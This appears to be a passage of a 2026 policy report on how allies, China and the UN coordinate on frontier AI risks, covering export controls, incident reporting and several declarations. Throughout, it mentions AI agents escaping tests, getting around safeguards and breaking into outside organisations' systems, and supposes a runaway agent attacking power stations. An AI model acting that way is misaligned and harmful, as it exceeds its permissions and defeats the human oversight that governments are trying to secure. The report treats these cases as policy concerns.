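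Nuclear officials also have agreed ways to measure a release of radiation. There is no such measure for an AI agent that has sent messages it shouldn't have, as the disagreement over OpenAI's smaller incidents shows. Allies could avoid part of this problem by choosing a simple trigger for warnings, such as an agent reaching an outside organisation's systems without permission. The Hugging Face and German website incidents and Anthropic's three cases would all have met it, even without proof of serious harm.

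The nuclear convention is a less useful guide to near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 comparison of nine safety-critical industries, examines how voluntary reporting can work alongside compulsory reporting and whether people who report should be anonymous. American aviation has long combined these ideas by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons.

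Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could similarly let AI companies submit anonymous, combined reports. Anonymity would be harder to preserve with frontier models, because so few companies build them that readers could often guess which one was involved. But an allied cyber agency would not need the company's name to act on a warning that agents had escaped through a particular piece of software. It would need the warning while the flaw was still open, which in OpenAI's case would have been in May or June.

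## Can allies deal with AI risks without China and other states?

Allied governments can do a good deal about AI risks on their own. They can guard and test their companies' models, repair their networks, and decide who may buy the machines that make advanced chips. But they can't make a Chinese developer test a model before releasing it, and they might not learn for days that one of its AI agents had escaped. China's best open models, which anyone can download, are now only months behind the best American ones, so these gaps would matter even if the allies agreed on everything else.

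### The argument for a small group

The argument for a US-led coalition without China, like the one American AI companies proposed at Évian, depends on three premises:

1. The allies have most of the leading AI capability, so rules for their companies would cover most of the danger.
2. They trust each other enough to share warnings, test results and perhaps the models themselves.
3. A few governments can agree faster than the 193 members of the United Nations, which matters when new models appear every few months.

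If all three are true, the allies should write rules first and let others join later. Rules against money laundering spread roughly this way, from a body the G7 created to most of the world.

Another motive is more self-interested. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* points out that whoever sets the standards for testing models and the conditions for using them will gain much of the power over AI.

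### How much of the capability do the allies have?

The first premise is true of the United States but not of most of its allies. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had about 15%, according to Tanner and colleagues. Britain, Japan, the EU and everyone else share the remaining 10%. If every ally except the United States agreed on strict rules, those rules would directly cover few of the companies that build frontier models.

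The other allies could pool their resources. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point to distributed training, in which data centres in different countries train the same model. Sweden might contribute low-carbon electricity, while another country contributes computers. But developers haven't yet shown that the newest distributed training techniques work at the scale of the largest frontier models, and pooling doesn't increase the total number of chips the allies have.

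The American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in computing power. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For hacking, the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

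The United States therefore has five times China's computing power but a lead of only a few months. One reason is that developers that are behind can read published research and train on a rival's outputs. The true lead may be somewhat longer because American companies have stronger models they have not released.

### Who makes the chips?

The allies are stronger in chipmaking, although the countries that matter most are outside the Five Eyes and AUKUS. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading AI chips, and others make some of the essential machines. The rest of the work depends heavily on four places.

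| Place | Role in making advanced AI chips | Which of the four groups it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on chips | OECD |
| Japan | Companies make machines that coat and clean the silicon, and most of the light-sensitive chemicals | G7 and OECD |
| South Korea | Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor | OECD |
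| Taiwan | TSMC manufactures most of the world's most advanced processors | None |

A country that lost access to any one of these would struggle to make leading chips in large numbers. This gives the Netherlands more influence over China's AI industry than Canada, Australia and New Zealand have together, even though it has no seat of its own in the G7.

Other countries outside the core groups matter for different reasons. Singapore tests models as a member of the network of AI institutes, India has huge numbers of users and engineers, and the United Arab Emirates has money and energy for data centres. France included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions at Évian, but guests at a G7 summit can't block its texts.

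### How three countries coordinated chip controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. American equipment makers worried that Dutch and Japanese competitors would take their customers. By the end of January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had reached an understanding, which they did not publish.

Japan and the Netherlands then each changed their own rules. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July. On 1 September the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. The Dutch had kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019. Neither government named China in its rules, which made the measures easier to defend diplomatically.

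This is good evidence for the small-group argument. Three governments closed an important loophole without a treaty or a new organisation, because each controlled something that China couldn't easily get elsewhere.

The Dutch rules, however, took effect almost 11 months after the American ones, and Chinese companies kept buying in the meantime. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 24% in the second quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling older orders, so not all of the increase came from companies rushing to buy before the deadline. In late August, Huawei began selling a phone with a surprisingly advanced Chinese-made processor, apparently produced on the older Dutch machines.

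South Korea and Taiwan were not part of the understanding. In December 2024 Washington extended its controls to some foreign-made equipment that relied on American technology, including equipment from both places. It exempted Dutch and Japanese equipment because those governments had similar rules. The United States can therefore impose some controls on partners without their agreement, but it needs their customs officers and companies to make the controls work.

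Partners also have to trust Washington to keep its own restrictions in place. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. To stop China from making chips like these, Dutch officials had refused ASML a licence, and Trump's decision may have given them reason to doubt that the refusal had achieved much.

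Nobody can say exactly how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. China's small share of the world's computing power suggests they have had some effect, but Kimi's three-month gap shows they haven't kept Chinese developers far behind the frontier. The controls may limit how many people and companies can use Chinese models at once more than they limit how good the best Chinese model is.

### What Pax Silica adds

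Pax Silica is an American-led group, coordinated by the US State Department, that aims to secure the supply of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration, and Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign. Tanner and colleagues report that ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at a second summit on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. All four places in the table therefore have some connection to the group, which is not true of the G7.

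Its practical work is modest so far. The State Department planned to fund three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The first aim is a digital system that records where shipments of chips and minerals come from. Panama's ports and customs authorities are to try it first. The system's stated purpose is to move trusted cargo faster, but its records might also help officials notice chips that disappear on the way to an approved buyer.

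Pax Silica covers supplies, so it does little about what happens after a developer has its chips. Members have not promised to test models, warn each other about escaped agents or share access to frontier models. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU joined while the American order barring their citizens from two Anthropic models was still in force. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that the attitude of many governments was to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

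### Do the allies trust each other?

The allies trust each other with a great deal of intelligence but much less with AI models. The June order treated Britain like any other foreign country, and in September the White House briefly asked American developers to make British testers wait. Al Majalla describes a West divided into layers, where some allies may get broad access to American models and others little or none.

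Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, which is outside the core groups, told Axios that governments should include trusted partners when designing such controls, so that they apply similar standards instead of having something "that gets imposed".

The allies also disagree about what to do. They split differently over each of three declarations on AI in 2025 and 2026.

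The first came from a summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, India, Canada and Japan, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, for almost opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that working with authoritarian governments was a mistake. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The text demanded little, as Britain complained, and this made it easier for China to sign.

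The second followed Canada's attempt to organise a smaller group. According to the Cabinet Office, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, brought together "like-minded" ministers on 18 September 2026 to strengthen cooperation on AI safety. The ministers do not appear to have published a text or a list of attendees. Four days later, Solomon said he had talked to G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation for AI safety, Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Minister says he’s working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

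In between, on 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests and broken into real systems. They wanted three things:

- Companies should have transparent safety procedures, with mandatory tests before release and enough access for independent experts.
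- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region get access to expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

These are requests, so the signatories did not commit to passing a law on mandatory testing. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported that the US government was rejecting any push to regulate AI that same week.

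President Macron's Paris Call of November 2026 was the third. Macron said two weeks later that 18 heads of state and government supported it.

| Country | Paris statement, February 2025 | Call for Control, at its launch in September 2026 | Paris Call, first nine signatories in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
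| Australia | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Zealand | Yes | No | No |
| France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | No |
| Italy | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No |

Canada is the only Five Eyes or G7 country with a "yes" in every column. Some absences may have ordinary explanations, such as a leader who had no time to study the text, and both 2026 declarations stayed open to more signatures. The United States has refused more consistently, and its refusals matter more.

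### Are small groups faster?

Small groups of allies sometimes act faster than larger ones. Allies reached their understanding on chip equipment about four months after the first American controls, and the Five Eyes agencies can publish joint advice within weeks. But AUKUS, with only three members, took years to announce its first signature project, and the G7 has yet to decide whether to create a senior group on frontier AI. A much larger group of governments, including the Soviet Union, agreed on the nuclear warning treaty only five months after Chernobyl.

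Members' interests seem to matter more than their number. Every government near a nuclear reactor wanted to hear about the next accident. On AI rules, a small group that includes the United States has most of the power but can't agree on much. A group without it agrees more easily but has little direct power over the developers.

Macron has suggested a way around this. In a message to a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he argued that developers should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If enough large economies required this, American companies would have a reason to comply whether or not Washington signed. But those countries could lose useful tools if developers refused.

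### The case for including China

Agreements among allies cannot protect them from every AI risk. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that harm from AI misuse or loss of control can cross borders, so a government may be unable to protect its citizens without cooperating with other states.

Open models are the clearest example. If Epoch AI's estimated lag of six to seven months applies to Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, an open model with similar hacking skills should appear between early December 2026 and early January 2027. Anyone with enough computing power could then run it, and no government could switch it off. The restrictions on Mythos would still have given defenders about half a year of valuable time to find and repair flaws.

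The small gap also limits how long the allies can hold back their own developers. The 30 days of early access allowed under the voluntary American scheme would use up about a third of a three-month lead. If the allies instead required six months of safety work, a Chinese developer could release an equally capable open model three months before the American one came out. Criminals would then download the Chinese model, even if the American one were safer.

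The allies can therefore manage short tests without China, but probably not a long pause. However, Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so an American pause might slow them too. The allies could not count on this, and the effect would fade as Chinese research improved.

The third reason for including other states is that they are already organizing without the allies. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to work together on innovation. Earlier that month, according to Tanner and colleagues, a Chinese government institute launched an initiative to pool methods for testing models. If this initiative develops separately from the allied network of AI institutes, countries could end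 up with two sets of tests and no way to compare the results.

Many smaller countries have had no say in either camp. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a UN meeting in July had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency as "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica. The allies complained in June that the seller's government could cut off the buyer, and a small state could easily want protection against that as well as the power to cut off a model itself.

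### Why agreement with China is hard

Checking whether a rival keeps its promises would be difficult. Analysts can use satellite images to estimate how much electricity a data centre uses, but the images can't show whether its computers are training a dangerous model or recommending videos. Inspectors would need to see records or equipment that companies and armed forces want to keep secret. If a government suspected its rival of cheating, it might break its own promises too.

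Shared information can also help the recipient attack. If the United States warned China that AI agents were escaping through a flaw in a certain program, Chinese hackers would learn which program to target. The same warning to Canada would carry much less risk.

These problems are serious for some tasks and minor for others. The allies have little reason to show China how they guard model weights or exactly how a model broke into a network, and the Five Eyes are much better suited to sharing such details. But the United States could use a very short message to warn China that an American agent has escaped and may be attacking Chinese power stations. The message would have to say that the attack was an accident and describe how to recognise the agent. China would have the same interest in warning the United States about a runaway Chinese agent, since an attack by one could look like an act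 of war.

States can make this kind of agreement without trusting each other. The Soviet Union and the United States set up a hotline in 1963 because they did not trust each other and wanted to avoid an unintended war.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have started something similar for AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither government appears to have published what counts as an incident, who answers at each end or how quickly one side must tell the other.

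President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement after the talks contained this promise.

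An unwritten promise is weak evidence of an agreement, particularly when only one side has described it. But this one builds on a November 2024 statement, in which both governments said publicly that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement they both kept would cover nearly every frontier model. But it could also leave out allies such as Britain or Japan, which might learn of a deal on model testing only after it was done and would have to live with limits they had no part in choosing.

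### The United Nations

Unlike the allied groups, the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 UN members, but it had no power to bind them. The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, in which governments ranked help with building their own AI skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues write that the United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised AI adoption and economic growth.

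A 40-member scientific panel advises the dialogue. Its first report warned that the length of software tasks AI agents can manage was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. The co-chairs left out policy recommendations because they thought these would make the panel look political, so someone else has to turn its findings into rules.

Political interest in AI was high by September, when 135 leaders raised concerns about it at the UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That week, the heads of major AI companies asked the UN to set controls on their technology, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

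At the November summit in Barbados, which the UN co-hosted, Guterres called for talks on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing, independent oversight and support for poorer countries. He wanted members to finish it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it. The Global Dialogue is due to meet only once more under its current mandate, in New York in May 2027.

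### Britain's Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to pursue an AI agreement through the G20, which is larger than the G7 but smaller than the UN. Its members include the United States, China, India and Russia, and Britain takes over its presidency in 2027. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

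The G20 has the right members for an agreement on frontier models, since nearly all the leading developers are based in G20 countries. Like the G7, though, it works by consensus. American objections to regulation and Chinese objections to inspection could reduce the text to a statement that humans should stay in charge. Burnham could get a more useful result with a smaller request, such as a list of contact points that can be reached at any hour.

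Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This makes some sense, because a British law that clashed with a later agreement would need rewriting. But if the talks drag on, Britain could spend another year or two with neither a law nor an agreement.

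### Which initiatives address loss of control?

Several of the newer ones do, probably because AI agents really did escape from tests in 2026.

| Initiative | Participants | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60, including China but not the US or UK | Not addressed directly |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Central: human control, tests before release and a possible international institution |
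| US-China talks, September and November 2026 | Two | Human control in the Chinese account; an incident channel with no published rules |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members | Safety and human oversight on the agenda; no commitments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries signed the agreement | Little public sign of it; mainly cooperation on innovation |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 18 leaders by late November, and AI companies | Named as a risk to evaluate; companies promise ways to shut models down |
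| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | G20 members, if they agree | Human oversight is a stated aim; no text yet |

The Paris Call has the most practical detail. Its signatories named loss of control among the risks that a common testing framework should cover, and agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. The text published by Government.nl also recognises the value of sharing timely information about "AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm, but the signatories promised only to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing it would help.

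The Call for Control contains the more ambitious idea, an institution that calls states to an emergency meeting when a model crosses a certain level of ability. Governments would have to agree beforehand on that level, which could be, for example, the ability to copy itself to outside computers and keep running there without help. They would also have to agree on who tests for it and what happens at the meeting. The signatories settled none of this, and they did not include the United States or China, where a model is most likely to reach such a level first.
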